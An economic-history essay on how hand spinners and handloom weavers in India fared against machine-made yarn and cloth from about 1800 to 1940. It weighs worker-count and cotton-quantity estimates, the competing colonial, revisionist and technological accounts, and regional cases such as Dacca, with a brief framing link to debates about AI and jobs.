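# What Indian handloom weavers' experience of machine-made cloth suggests about AI and jobs

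## Indian cloth-making and the arrival of machine-made yarn and cloth

Indian handloom weavers make cloth on looms powered by their own hands and feet. Before the nineteenth century, India produced and exported more cotton cloth than any other country, all of it woven on these looms from hand-spun thread. From about 1800, its spinners and weavers faced competition from machines, first in Britain and then, from the 1850s, in India. Hand spinning almost died out. Handloom weaving survived on a large scale, and in 1942 a government committee still counted nearly two million handlooms, including those used part-time. Historians dispute how many people lost their living, what happened to the incomes of the rest, and whether machinery, foreign trade or British rule caused the harm. More recently, people have cited the weavers in arguments about artificial intelligence and jobs, as an example of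 skilled workers facing a cheaper machine-made substitute.

### From cotton to cloth

Cotton fibre grows around seeds, so workers first strip the seeds out. They then loosen, clean and comb the fibre until it lies roughly in one direction. The spinner draws it out and twists it into yarn, in India usually on a small hand-turned wheel called a charkha. The weaver's household stretches hundreds of lengths of yarn side by side on the loom to form the warp, and the weaver passes a cross-thread, the weft, over and under them with a shuttle. The cloth may then be bleached, dyed or printed.

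The trade measures the fineness of yarn by its count, the number of 840-yard lengths that weigh one pound, so a higher count means a finer thread. A pound of fairly ordinary 20s yarn is about nine and a half miles long. The most famous muslins of Dacca (now Dhaka, in Bangladesh) used counts above 200s, according to Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. Spinners made this yarn on a hand wheel, and a pound of it was more than 95 miles long.

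Women did most of the spinning, at home and in the gaps between other work. A spinning wheel cost one or two days of a man's wages even in 1898, so a poor household could own one. Weaving, however, was a trade. Comparatively few people in India wove, as Nagar points out, and most of them did it full time, whereas farming families in China's Yangtze delta commonly wove as a sideline. Assam, in India's north-east, was an exception, as women there wove part-time at home. Castes and communities specialised in particular cloths. In the Central Provinces, according to Gadre's survey of the historical debate, *Deindustrialisation and the Drain Theory* (2021), the Koshtis made high-quality silk goods, the Koris and Mahars wove coarse cloth, and the Momins of Burhanpur, who were Muslim weavers, worked gold and silver wire into their cloth.

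Spinning also needed more workers than weaving. A 1776 report on Dacca's export trade gave figures of 80,000 spinners and 25,200 weavers, though that trade used unusually fine yarn, which is slow to spin.

Machine-made yarn affected hand spinners and handloom weavers differently, and much of the confusion about this history comes from grouping them together as "textile workers". Spinners sold yarn and weavers bought it, so when cheap mill yarn (thread from a factory, British or Indian) reached a district, it took away the spinners' customers and cut the weavers' costs. Mechanisation also raised output per worker more in spinning than in weaving. Spinners had few ways to avoid the competition, because one thread can mostly be substituted for another. Government officers who tested both kinds found that mill yarn was more even than hand-spun yarn of the same count and withstood strain better.

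Cloth is less interchangeable than yarn. The power loom, which runs on steam, water or electricity, was faster than the handloom, but only on plain and repetitive weaves. A pattern in several colours requires repeated changes of weft, and each change slows the machine. Nagar gives the example of ordinary dress, where the man's dhoti was usually plain white cloth and easy to mass-produce, while the woman's sari usually carried decoration and suited the handloom. A weaver's prospects therefore depended heavily on whether the household made factory-competing or factory-resistant cloth. Factory-competing cloth was the plain, standard kind that a power loom could also make. Factory-resistant cloth included patterned, bordered, very coarse or very fine pieces that power looms could not make cheaply.

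### What happened, in order

In the early 1700s the complaints about cheap foreign cloth came from Europe. An essay on protectionism in The India Forum (2025) says that Daniel Defoe and others accused Indian imports of undermining home industry with cheap labour. The historian Prasannan Parthasarathi, whom the essay cites, thinks they were wrong about the low wages. Acts of Parliament shut Indian cottons out of most of the English market between 1701 and 1722, but English merchants kept selling them elsewhere. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2005), in *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent*, report that Indian textiles made up about 38 per cent of the West African trade in the 1730s, 22 per cent in the 1780s and 3 per cent in the 1840s. Part of that loss came before British factories could have caused it. These exports are easy to overemphasise because company archives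 document them unusually well, but Nagar reckons that they were only a small share of what Indian looms produced.

British inventors mechanised spinning from the 1760s, and by 1781 European manufacturers were making muslin in the Dacca style. The power loom followed in 1785 but took several decades to become common. In 1817 the East India Company, the trading corporation that by then governed much of India, stopped buying cloth at Dacca. Machine-spun yarn arrived there in 1824, according to James Taylor, a British official who lived there. Dacca's weavers quickly adopted it. By 1846 imported yarn made up more than nine-tenths of the yarn they used that was finer than 30s count, although the finest muslins still needed local hand-spun thread.

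British cloth became a substantial part of Indian cloth consumption after 1840. High transport costs protected spinners and weavers away from the ports for longer, until railways and steamships lowered those costs in the second half of the century. Indian merchants built their own mills in the same period. There had been a mill in Calcutta since 1832, but the lasting industry began in Bombay in the 1850s, mostly with spinning.

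The short fibres of north Indian cotton also protected the region's hand spinners at first. Early machinery handled these fibres badly, so foreign mills bought the cotton only when they had no choice, as during the American Civil War of 1861 to 1865. Manufacturers adapted their machines to Indian fibre and kept buying it after the war, so hand spinners had to bid against mills for cotton that had once been nearly theirs alone. By 1880 mills in India were spinning on a large scale, and hand spinning soon became too small to affect the national totals.

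Handloom output fell between 1860 and 1880 and then recovered, passing its old peak by 1900. After that, many weavers adopted the flying shuttle, a device that throws the weft thread across the loom mechanically and so lets one person weave faster. It had been invented in England in 1733 and known in India since the late eighteenth century. By 1920 Indian factories wove more cloth than the country imported. In 1940 handloom weavers still produced more cloth than in 1900, although there were fewer of them.

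### Two meanings of deindustrialization

This is usually called deindustrialization, which Clingingsmith and Williamson define as labour moving out of manufacturing and into agriculture. They distinguish a "strong" form, in which the number of manufacturing workers falls, from a "weak" form, in which only their share of total employment falls. Plainer names for these are absolute and relative deindustrialization. Suppose a country has 2 million weavers in a workforce of 50 million, and a century later has 3 million in a workforce of 100 million. The weavers' share has fallen from 4 per cent to 3 per cent, which is relative deindustrialization, even though there are a million more of them. Two historians could use these same figures correctly and still disagree about whether the country had deindustrialized, because one counted workers and the other measured their share.

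India's share of world industrial output is often confused with these figures. It fell from about 25 per cent in 1750 to 2 per cent in 1900, according to the figures Clingingsmith and Williamson use. A country's share can fall simply because other countries produce more, so this decline doesn't show how many Indian jobs were lost. Nagar also objects to using "deindustrialization" to mean that India industrialised less than other countries, since by the early twentieth century India had one of the largest factory cotton industries in the world.

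### Three accounts of the weavers' fate

The oldest account blames colonial trade. Indian critics in Bombay were making this case in the 1840s. Gadre describes Bhaskar Tarkhadkar, who responded to a newspaper's call for submissions in 1841 with a piece about the wretched state of weavers on the Konkan coast and about raw materials that left India cheaply and came back as expensive finished goods. Karl Marx's version spread furthest. In *The British Rule in India*, a dispatch in the New York Daily Tribune of 25 June 1853, he wrote that the British intruder "broke up the Indian hand-loom and destroyed the spinning-wheel". He argued that Britain first drove Indian cottons from the European market, then sent yarn to India, and finally flooded India with cloth. By the article's figures, British exports of muslin to India rose from under a million yards in 1824 to over 64 million in 1837, while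 Dacca's population fell from 150,000 to 20,000. Marx thought the break-up of a village economy that had joined farming to hand manufacture was worse than the towns' decline. In *Capital* (1867), he used stronger language, describing the "wholesale extinction of Indian hand-loom weavers" in the translation on Bibliomania.

Indian nationalists made the charge part of a wider theory of how British rule impoverished India. Dadabhai Naoroji, a founder of the nationalist movement, argued that Britain drained wealth from India every year through an export surplus for which Indians received no adequate return. The surplus covered, among other things, the costs of the British armed forces and officials' allowances. Romesh Chunder Dutt, a former colonial administrator turned historian, accused Parliament of asking how India could grow cotton for British looms but never how to improve Indian looms.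 In 1976 the economist Amiya Kumar Bagchi conceded that machines had ruined hand workers in Britain and Germany too, but argued that new industries in those countries could absorb displaced workers. In a colony, Bagchi argued, the new jobs appeared in another country, so many artisans who lost their work were left permanently without any.

On this view, colonial power determined where the mills stood and who worked in them, so blaming technology for the damage does not excuse British rule.

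The revisionist account starts from the fact that weavers buy yarn. Morris David Morris, an American economic historian, argued in 1963 that cheap mill yarn made handlooms more competitive, and that Indians bought more cloth as it became cheaper, so a yard of imports need not have displaced a yard of handwoven cloth. Morris later estimated that the number of handloom weavers had actually grown between 1800 and 1947. Part of the reasoning, as Gadre summarises it, is a simple inference. If the yarn available to handlooms increased and weaving technique stayed the same, then either more people were weaving or the existing weavers were working more of the year. (The flying shuttle matters here, since it breaks the second condition.)

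Later revisionists care less about the total. Tirthankar Roy, a historian of the Indian economy, argues that machines competed with handlooms over a limited range of cloth, so some artisans declined while others prospered, and that the winners gained at least as much as the losers lost. Douglas Haynes, who studied the weaving towns of western India, describes weavers and merchants as finding new markets and reorganising their work, with some eventually buying power looms. *'Deindustrialization' Revisited* (Harnetty, 1991) presents the choice between the two accounts as whether the handloom industry collapsed under British imports or the weavers managed to adapt.

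Nagar agrees with the revisionists that handloom weaving survived, but disagrees with nearly everyone about what its survival means. In this third account, technology reduced employment in cotton textiles much more than trade did. If India had shut its ports, Indian mills with the same machines would still have put the hand spinners out of work. The number of weavers also fell after 1900 as the flying shuttle spread, while tariffs on foreign cloth were rising. Nationalists saw the handloom's decline as a cause of India's poverty, whereas Nagar calls the handloom's survival "a symptom of it". Less skilled weavers moved between the loom and farm labour, and farm wages were so low that weaving by hand could still pay as well. The argument is recent and still developing. *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar 2026, Economic History Review), its latest version, gives new employment estimates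 for 1800 to 1940.

All three accounts accept that hand spinning collapsed. They disagree about what happened to the weavers, and about how spinners and weavers would have fared if Britain had not ruled India or if nobody had invented the machines.

### The bones of the weavers

Popular versions of the story often repeat one sentence. *Colonial deindustrialisation and the silent textile catastrophe* (2025), an article in the Indian weekly *Organiser*, says that Governor-General William Bentinck witnessed the devastation and remarked that "The bones of the cotton weavers are bleaching the plains of India". A genuine source exists for half of the usual quotation.

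The full quotation comes from *Capital*. In the text on Bibliomania, Marx quotes an unnamed Governor-General as reporting in 1834–35 that the misery "hardly finds a parallel in the history of commerce", followed by the sentence about the bones. Bentinck was Governor-General until 1835, which is presumably why the quotation is attributed to him.

The first sentence can be traced to an earlier source. In UK Parliament's *Hand loom weavers*, the record of a Commons debate on 28 July 1835, the MP John Bowring reads from correspondence between the Governor-General and the East India Company about Dacca. The passage describes the suffering in India as "scarcely to be paralleled in the history of commerce", which is close enough to Marx's wording to be the same remark. It also relays what the Company's directors in London had declared about losing the cloth trade, so it is not a direct eyewitness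 account. Bowring does not mention bones, and no source earlier than Marx has been found for the sentence about them. Marx did not necessarily make it up, since it may appear in another dispatch or speech, but the present evidence does not support attributing it to Bentinck.

Bowring's purpose also differed greatly from that of the later writers who used the passage. The House was debating a bill to regulate the wages of Britain's own handloom weavers, and Bowring, a free trader, opposed it and cited Dacca as a warning. He said that English power looms had made the Indian weavers' cloth unsaleable, that many of the weavers had died of hunger and most of the others had gone into farming, and that a thousand such bills would not have kept up their wages. His account of the deaths in Bengal is second-hand, and he was a politician with a case to make. But the speech shows that people were arguing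 over whether to blame machines or policy while the Dacca trade was still failing.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Historians use counts of workers and yards of cloth to estimate how much hand work disappeared. India had no national census for most of the nineteenth century, so they have to construct these counts. Nagar does this by combining the amount of cotton and yarn that went into the industry with plausible figures for what one person could produce. National totals can hide one town's ruin behind another's growth, so historians need local studies to learn which products and places survived.

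Neither of these shows how well anyone lived. Wages and prices are the evidence for that, and Clingingsmith and Williamson favour them for the early period because far more of them survive than employment figures. Laws, tariff schedules and records of who owned the yarn, looms and mills help show who was in a position to keep the gains from cheaper production.

Whether trade or technology caused the displacement is harder to determine, because it requires estimating what would have happened in an India with closed ports, say, or without spinning machines. Such an estimate requires an economic model and is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Surveys since independence in 1947 cover what handloom work pays after decades of government protection. None of this material can establish that office workers or programmers today are in the weavers' position. That comparison requires employment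 and business data from the last two years.

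## Worker counts and cloth quantities: how much hand work disappeared

Historians have two ways of estimating how many Indian spinners and weavers lost their work in the nineteenth century. One is to compare an early local survey with a later census of the same districts and see how the share of people in each trade changed. This method relies on attempts to count people, but it covers only a few districts. The other is to work out how much cotton stayed in India, how much yarn and cloth it could have made, and how many people that would have taken. This method covers the whole country, but historians have to infer the number of workers from an assumption about how much one person could produce.

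### Bihar in 1810 and 1901

Between 1809 and 1813 Francis Buchanan Hamilton, a surveyor for the East India Company, recorded population, trades and earnings in the part of Bihar along the Ganges. In 1976 Amiya Kumar Bagchi compared these records with the 1901 census. Bagchi estimated how many people depended on manufacturing, including workers' families, and removed commercial workers from the 1901 figures so that both dates covered the same occupations. According to Gadre, the share of the population living from manufacturing had fallen by more than half. Most of the workers affected were spinners. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) rearranges Bagchi's numbers and reports that spinners fell from 82 per cent of industrial workers in 1809–13 to 15 per cent in 1901.

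Bagchi had to assume a family size to estimate the number of dependants from the number of workers, and tried two versions. The choice matters because nearly all the spinners were women who spun in the afternoons. By Buchanan Hamilton's figures, a woman earned about 3.25 rupees a year from spinning, while a male day labourer who worked 200 days earned about 8. A family could hardly have lived on a spinner's earnings, so Clingingsmith and Williamson prefer the more modest of Bagchi's two estimates, though both show a substantial fall.

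Vicziany (1979), in *The Deindustrialization of India in the Nineteenth Century*, challenged the validity of the comparison. As Gadre summarises the critique, the early data did not separate farm work from industrial work, and many townspeople farmed. Census officials also changed their definitions of occupations between 1881 and 1931. In a mostly agrarian economy, people often worked in several sectors at once, so a neat division into agriculture, manufacturing and services may not fit. Bagchi replied in the same year that the study had already reclassified the 1901 occupations, and that Buchanan Hamilton's detail on artisans' incomes made the two dates comparable. Bagchi also argued that industrial decline had itself blurred the occupations. Bagchi may be right about this, but the argument relies on the decline that the comparison is supposed to establish.

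Orr contributed to the debate in 1980, and Krishnamurty's *Deindustrialisation in Gangetic Bihar during the nineteenth century* (1985) re-examined the same evidence. An early survey could exaggerate the loss by overestimating the population or the number of spinners per loom, or by counting part-time spinners as full-time workers. Overestimating the population distorts the number of jobs more than their share, because if a surveyor estimated spinners as a proportion of the population, the count would be too high but the proportion would not change.

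The ratio of spinners to looms is a useful check on worker counts, because a loom can use only so much yarn. Nagar's thesis has the figures for a rough estimate. Buchanan Hamilton's figures for coarse cloth in South Bihar average 773 square yards per loom per year, which would take about 120 pounds of yarn at the weight per yard that Nagar assumes for the period. A Bhagalpur spinner who also cleaned and carded her cotton could make about 26 pounds in 250 full days. One loom therefore needed four or five full-time spinners, or about nine women who spun for half the day. If the cloth was made from very thick yarn, both numbers could double. A count of nine spinners per loom is therefore possible, but it would be a mistake to treat it as nine full-time jobs.

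Later national censuses don't settle when the loss happened. In 1950 Colin Clark published figures in which manufacturing, mining and construction fell from 28.4 per cent of the workforce in 1881 to 12.4 per cent in 1911. Daniel Thorner re-examined the census in 1962 and showed that Clark's tabulations were misleading. In Thorner's revision, the shares barely changed after 1901, and men's employment outside agriculture fell only slightly between 1881 and 1901. Clingingsmith and Williamson combine this with Bagchi's result and conclude that most of the fall came in the first half of the nineteenth century. That doesn't follow, because Bagchi's two dates are about ninety years apart, and ruling out the years after 1881 still leaves seven decades in which the loss could have happened. Thorner's figure for the small decline before 1901 also covers only men, so it leaves out the hand spinners,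 who were women.

Morris's claim that the number of handloom weavers grew between 1800 and 1947 rests on an estimate of the workforce in 1800. Official statistics for 1950 put 4.69 million people in the handloom industry in India and Pakistan, 3.13 million of them actually weaving. Assuming that India had 103 to 125 million people in 1800, about half of them workers, Morris calculated that an industry of the same size would then have needed 7.6 to 9.4 per cent of the workforce. Morris thought this share was too high and concluded that the industry had probably grown. The argument depends heavily on the population figure. Roy (2011), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, uses a later reconstruction that gives 200 million people for 1795. If half of them worked, the industry would have needed less than 5 per cent of the workforce, which is much easier to believe.

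### Working back from raw cotton

Roy wanted to know how much cloth Indians wore, but the same calculation gives the amount that Indian hands made. It starts from the cotton crop. For 1860 it goes like this:

- Farmers grew cotton on 5.04 million acres. At 90 pounds of cleaned cotton an acre, that is about 454 million pounds.
- Merchants exported 204 million pounds, leaving 250 million.
- Quilts and other non-textile uses took a tenth, leaving 225 million.
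- A quarter of that was lost in spinning, leaving 168 million pounds of hand-spun yarn.
- Weavers also used 31 million pounds of imported yarn, so they had about 199 million pounds in all.
- At 5.2 square yards of cloth to the pound, they wove 1,035 million square yards.

Nagar's thesis uses a later version of Roy's quantities to estimate the number of workers. If one spinner made 37 pounds of yarn in a full working year, 168 million pounds was a year's work for about 4.5 million spinners. If one weaver made 403 square yards of cloth, 1,035 million square yards was a year's work for 2.57 million weavers. For the weaver figure, the thesis assumes two people per loom, because someone had to prepare the yarn.

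Some of these inputs are much better than others. The export figures come from trade statistics and are good. The yield of 90 pounds an acre comes from a royal commission's figures for 1914 to 1927. Roy justifies using it for earlier years by arguing that the yield of Indian cotton depended on soil and climate, which change little. But one survey in the 1840s found yields from 50 to 150 pounds within a single district. The allowance for quilts is, in Roy's words, "not much more than a guess". The loss in spinning comes from Lancashire trials with cotton from Gujarat. For 1820 and 1840 Roy uses a higher ratio of cloth to yarn, 6.5 square yards to the pound. This comes from a Major Briggs, who showed a parliamentary committee a bundle of clothes for one Indian man and one Indian woman that contained 32.5 square yards of cloth and weighed five pounds.

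Roy tested the method on 1900, when good statistics on mill yarn also existed. The cotton method gave 330 million pounds of yarn, close to the 353 million in the mill statistics. By 1940 the two figures were far apart, for reasons Roy could not determine, and the series uses yarn statistics from 1920 onwards. There are no acreage figures for 1795, so Roy offers a range of 170 to 221 million pounds of hand-spun yarn, depending on whether cloth consumption per head or the size of the cotton crop is assumed to have stayed the same until 1820. On this evidence, hand spinning could have shrunk by a twentieth or by more than a quarter before 1820.

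An earlier calculation of the same type, in an unpublished study by Amalendu Guha, gave a far steeper decline. Guha estimated that handlooms had 419 million pounds of yarn in 1850, 240 million in 1870 and 221 million in 1900. Clingingsmith and Williamson cite this as evidence that the decline was almost complete by 1870. Guha's figure for 1850 is more than double Roy's for 1860. Roy attributes the difference to Guha's use of an improbably large cotton acreage and too small an allowance for waste in spinning.

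In *Employment in nineteenth century Indian textiles* (1983), Michael Twomey instead estimated how Indians' purchases of cloth responded to price and income after 1880, when the statistics were better, and used that relationship to predict how much cloth they had bought in earlier decades. Imports were small before 1850, so most of the predicted cloth must have been Indian. Twomey then multiplied the quantities by the labour needed for each yard of cloth and pound of yarn to estimate employment. The method treats handmade and mill cloth as interchangeable, which probably overstates early Indian production. Roy adds that it relied on national income figures that economists have since largely discarded.

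Nagar's employment estimates are nevertheless close to Twomey's when both use the same number of workers per loom. Nagar estimates nearly twice as many hand spinners in 1880, but their numbers were falling steeply then, so a few years' difference in timing would explain the gap. The general agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Twomey estimates more cloth than Nagar but also assumes that each worker made more of it, and the two differences happen to cancel.

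### Nagar's estimates for all India

The table gives the main series from Nagar's thesis. Nagar's 2026 article uses the same method.

| Year | Handloom cloth (million square yards) | Handloom weavers (millions) | Yarn made in India, by hand and in mills (million pounds) | Hand spinners (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1,066 | 2.65 | 161 | 4.35 |
| 1840 | 1,027 | 2.55 | 142 | 3.84 |
| 1860 | 1,035 | 2.57 | 168 | 4.54 |
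| 1880 | 677 | 1.68 | 188 | 2.89 |
| 1900 | 1,144 | 2.84 | 573 | about 0.81 |
| 1920 | 1,284 | 2.43 | 660 | about 0.81 |
| 1940 | 1,945 | 2.10 | 1,265 | 0.81 |

These figures count part-time workers as fractions of full-time ones. The spinner figures for 1900 and 1920 are rough because Roy's quantities include no hand-spun yarn in those years, which can't be literally true. Nagar thinks the real number of spinners was probably close to the 1940 figure.

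On these estimates, neither trade had shrunk much by 1860, four decades after British yarn began to arrive. This counts against the older view that British imports had ruined the weavers by the 1830s. But the early estimates may rest on inconsistent acreage figures. District officials reported 3.44 million acres of cotton for 1860, which Roy thought far too low and raised to 5.04 million, mainly by correcting the returns for central and southern India. Roy also argues that acreage changed little between 1840 and 1860, yet the paper's figure for 1840 is 3.4 million acres, which matches the uncorrected 1860 total. If the corrected acreage also applied in 1840, there would have been about 6.5 million spinners and 4.1 million weavers that year, and both trades would have lost well over a quarter of their workers by 1860.

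So the all-India series alone can't prove that the heavy losses came after 1860. Evidence from Bengal supports the later date better. Nagar estimated yarn use there largely from records of cotton passing through customs posts and found no large absolute fall before the 1850s.

### Two falls in handloom weaving

The number of handloom weavers fell by 0.89 million, about a third, between 1860 and 1880. It then recovered completely, but fell again by 0.74 million between 1900 and 1940.

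In the first fall, weavers lost work because they sold less cloth. Handloom output fell from 1,035 to 677 million square yards while imports and Indian mill output rose. The loss was much smaller than the growth of imports would suggest, because Indians also bought more cloth. By Roy's figures, consumption per head rose from 5.1 square yards in 1820 to 8.2 in 1880 and 15.2 in 1940, so much of the imported cloth met new demand. By 1880 India was importing 1,334 million square yards a year, enough to have kept 3.3 million handloom weavers busy. If each imported yard had replaced a handwoven one, the handloom trade would have nearly disappeared.

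The assumed output per weaver doesn't affect the proportion lost in this period, because Nagar uses the same figure for 1860 and 1880. If weavers actually produced a quarter more, there were fewer of them at both dates, but the number still fell by a third. Nagar suspects that the real loss was smaller than 0.89 million, because the weavers who gave up mostly made simple cloth. Simple cloth is quick to weave, so fewer weavers would have been needed to make the lost yards of cloth.

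The size of the cotton crop matters far more. By 1880 exports took about 60 per cent of it, and the calculation treats the rest as material for Indian yarn and cloth, so a small error in the crop estimate produces a proportionally larger error in the remainder. If the average yield in 1880 was 100 pounds an acre instead of 90, there were about 2.4 million handloom weavers and almost no fall since 1860. If it was 80 pounds, there were about one million. Applying the same yield to both 1860 and 1880 gives a fall of between 0.6 and 1.2 million. A decline is therefore the most likely reading, but the estimates are not reliable to two decimal places.

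The recovery by 1900 depends on a revised estimate of that year's output. Roy's 2011 paper estimates that handlooms made only 646 million square yards that year, even less than in 1880, and doesn't show them passing their old peak until some time between 1920 and 1940. Nagar replaced the figure with one for 1901–02, because plague in Bombay had cut the mills' yarn output in 1900, and raised the assumed number of yards woven from each pound of yarn to match the rest of the series. Both changes are reasonable, and together they give 1,144 million. Roy's original figure would imply about 1.6 million weavers in 1900, and a rise in their number by 1940 rather than a fall.

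The second fall was different because handloom output grew by 70 per cent between 1900 and 1940. The loss of weavers therefore depends entirely on Nagar's estimate that each weaver came to make more than twice as much cloth, mainly because many had adopted the flying shuttle. Nagar starts from about 2.1 million handloom workers in 1940 and works backwards, assuming that a loom made four yards in 1900 for every six and a half in the late 1930s. That gives 805 square yards a year.

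This is a cautious figure, chosen to avoid understating how many weavers there had been. Nagar thinks a less cautious one would lower the numbers before 1900 by about a quarter. The thesis uses the same output figure for 1900 itself. Taking a quarter off that year's 2.84 million weavers gives 2.13 million, very close to the 1940 total, which would mean there was almost no second fall.

Independent reports of loom output mostly support a figure close to Nagar's. The government committee that surveyed the handlooms in 1942 used a rate equal to 889 square yards a year for looms without the flying shuttle. At that rate, there were about 2.6 million weavers in 1900 and roughly half a million fewer by 1940. In the 1870s, the Madras revenue board asked experienced weavers how much yarn a loom used, and they said 162 pounds a year, close to the 155 that Nagar's assumptions imply. But output varied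 enormously by fabric. A 20-square-yard piece of the finest Dacca muslin took a year to weave, while a Punjab weaver of very coarse cloth could make well over a thousand square yards in the same time. A national average therefore depends on the mix of cloth, which nobody recorded.

Part-time weaving adds another uncertainty. The 1942 committee counted nearly two million looms, but the total falls to 1.62 million if two half-used looms count as one. Most of the difference comes from Assam, where almost all weaving was part-time. Comparing a count of looms with an estimate of full-time workers can therefore overstate or understate the change in jobs by several hundred thousand.

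Handloom weavers' share of India's population changed more steadily than their number. Calculated with Roy's population figures, their share was about 1.3 per cent in 1820, just under 1 per cent in 1900 and about 0.5 per cent in 1940. It fell between 1820 and 1900 even though there were slightly more weavers in 1900.

### The much larger loss in hand spinning

Hand spinning lost about 3.7 million full-time jobs between 1860 and 1900, around four times as many as weaving lost in its first fall. Over the same period, India's total yarn output more than tripled, and by 1900 the country was exporting a good deal of it. Between 1860 and 1880, output of hand-spun yarn fell from 168 to 107 million pounds, but Indian mills added 81 million pounds, which more than replaced the loss.

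When yarn production moved to mills, the jobs did not move with it because mills needed so few people. In 1900, about 133,000 mill workers spun 573 million pounds of yarn, or some 4,300 pounds each, about 116 times the 37 pounds a hand spinner made. Spinning the same quantity by hand would have taken more than 15 million people. The gap was smaller in weaving, where a mill worker made about 47 times as much cloth as a handloom weaver that year.

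The figure of 37 pounds a year is an average of 34 reports from India and China, most of them for coarse yarn, and it allows one day of preparation for each day of spinning. On that basis, the reports range from 13 to 96 pounds. Several also included the time spent removing the seeds from the cotton, and Nagar adjusted those reports to exclude it. Before the adjustment, most of them gave about 25 pounds a year. If removing the seeds is counted as part of the spinner's job, there were about 6.7 million full-time spinners in 1860.

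Output much higher than Nagar's figure is hard to believe for mechanical reasons. In the 1920s, campaigners for hand spinning said that a person could make half a pound of 20s yarn in a ten-hour day. D. M. Amalsad, textile expert to the Madras government, noted that an Indian spinning wheel produces thread only while the spinner's hand draws backwards. He estimated that spinners made about eight of these strokes a minute, but the campaigners' figure required fourteen. Even a power-driven spindle in a modern mill made no more than 0.45 pounds of such yarn in the same time.

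The proportion of spinners lost is fairly certain, whatever the right figure for their number. Nagar assumes the same output per spinner throughout, so the number of spinners falls by the same 82 per cent as the quantity of hand-spun yarn, which dropped from 168 million pounds in 1860 to 30 million in 1940. The 1860 quantity is open to the same doubts about acreage and yield as the weaving figures, but no plausible correction would show that hand spinning mostly survived.

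Nagar compares these losses with Britain's, using other historians' estimates that Britain had about half a million hand spinners before mechanisation and that the power loom displaced a quarter of a million cotton handloom weavers. India had roughly 250 million people in 1860, and Britain had at most a tenth as many. Britain's losses therefore came to at least 3 per cent of its population, while India's came to slightly under 2 per cent, counting the spinners and the first fall in weaving together. By this measure mechanisation disrupted Britain more, although India lost several times as many jobs.

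More women probably lost earnings from spinning than the number of jobs suggests. Nagar's estimate is based on spinners working 250 full days a year, but the women in Buchanan Hamilton's survey spun in the afternoons. If half a day was typical across India, work equivalent to 3.7 million full-time jobs was shared among more than seven million women, each of whom lost a part-time income.

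## Studies of regions, towns and products: which work survived

The all-India estimates count square yards of handwoven cloth of every kind from every region. By 1900 the total had passed its 1860 level, but more of the work was now in the Punjab and the south, and less in Bengal. Studies of particular products, towns and provinces help explain which weavers stayed in business.

### Why some cloth stayed with the handloom

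Cloth that needed frequent changes of weft, for a pattern or a new colour, favoured the handloom. Both kinds of loom had to stop for each change, but the owner of a power loom lost much more, because the machine was far more expensive and had to run fast to recover the money. Even in the 1940s a simple handloom cost at most 5 rupees, according to Nagar, or about 15 days' wages. Small orders also favoured the handloom, because a mill had to set up its looms again for each new design.

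Very coarse handloom cloth survived competition from the mills for other reasons. *'Deindustrialization' Revisited* reproduces labour costs that the Indian Industrial Commission published in 1918. The labour needed to turn a pound of yarn into cloth cost about 7 annas for coarse cloth, 18 for medium-quality dhoti cloth and 68 for fine turbans (there were 16 annas in a rupee). A machine could therefore save little labour on coarse cloth. Fine turbans took a great deal of labour, but it was hard to speed up. Dhoti cloth was the most exposed, because it took a fair amount of labour and most of it was routine. Coarse cloth also had to last. In the remote Chanda district of central India in the 1860s, weavers used English yarn only for second-class goods because it was weaker than the local thread.

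Wielenga (2015), in *The geography of weaving in early nineteenth-century south India*, used paintings, archives and statistics to reconstruct what people wore in the inland south. Most of the cloth was white or nearly white, and of coarse to middling quality. Poor weavers in almost every part of the countryside made the coarse, durable kinds, while full-time specialists in larger settlements made the patterned and fine ones. Decoration alone therefore can't explain why handlooms survived in the south. Many weavers there must have relied on coarse cloth or changed what they made.

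Many households bought both machine-made and handwoven cloth. Nagar suggests that money saved on a mill-made dhoti sometimes went towards a handwoven sari, a turban or wedding clothes. The quantities fit this. Handlooms' share of India's cloth supply fell from more than half in 1860 to about 32 per cent in 1880, but was still close to 30 per cent in 1900, 1920 and 1940. (The 1900 figure includes Nagar's upward revision of output. Without it, the share would be nearer a fifth.) *Handloom weaving* (Roy 1999) also finds a roughly stable share from the 1890s to the 1930s.

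If handloom and machine-made cloth had still been close substitutes, buyers should have switched between them as prices changed. Nagar found no clear sign of this in the period from 1900 to 1938. But official statistics rarely recorded handloom prices, so Nagar had to calculate them from yarn prices, wages and an assumed output per weaver. The 1942 government committee thought price competition between handlooms and power looms was decisive.

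A product could also lose its protection. In 1866 British officials had J. Forbes Watson examine Indian handloom cloth to see which articles British factories could profitably supply, and he compiled 18 volumes of samples. British manufacturers never matched India's dyers and printers and mostly exported plain cloth, but they succeeded with a dyed cloth called Turkey red. It competed with the red cloth for which Umrer, a town in the Nagpur district of the Central Provinces, was famous. In 1900 Burhanpur, in the same provinces, had about 10,000 looms making turban cloth and silk-bordered saris. Both trades declined after 1921, and the town's dyers and metal-thread workers lost work along with the weavers.

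Decorated saris kept some handloom weavers in work, but hand spinners had almost no comparable product. In the Nimar district, which includes Burhanpur, English yarn cost a quarter as much as local yarn in the late 1860s. It had completely replaced hand-spun yarn except in the finest cloth, even though officials there considered it weaker and less clean. Later government tests found the opposite. A weaver could hide a good deal of ordinary mill yarn in a handsome sari, and the buyer was paying for the weaving. When Gandhi's followers revived hand spinning in the 1920s, weavers of fine cloth in the Central Provinces gained nothing because the new thread was too uneven to use.

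### Dacca

At the height of Dacca's export trade, most of the cloth it sold was of kinds that European machines could later make. Its most famous fabrics were exceptions, such as jamdani, a figured muslin whose patterns weavers formed on the loom itself, which a power loom could not do.

The 1776 report that counted Dacca's spinners and weavers also listed 8,400 looms working for export, a category that by then included sales to other parts of India. The historian Rajat Datta gives only 7,000 looms for that year, and 5,658 for 1786. The trade held up until shortly before 1800 and had practically ended by 1820. But in 1846 Dacca still had about 4,410 looms weaving yarn finer than 30s, most of it imported.

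In 1776 there were three weavers to a loom. At that rate, the looms of 1846 employed about 13,200 weavers, roughly 12,000 fewer than in 1776. (Nagar gives the loss as 13,230, which seems to be the number who remained.) Far more spinners lost their work, about 74,000 of the 80,000 by Nagar's estimate, which applies the share of imported yarn in 1846 to the original number of spinners. The looms were also using less yarn by then, so the true loss was probably somewhat higher. Some of these spinners could have kept working with cotton by making coarser yarn and cloth for local buyers, though for a skilled spinner this would have meant a large drop in income.

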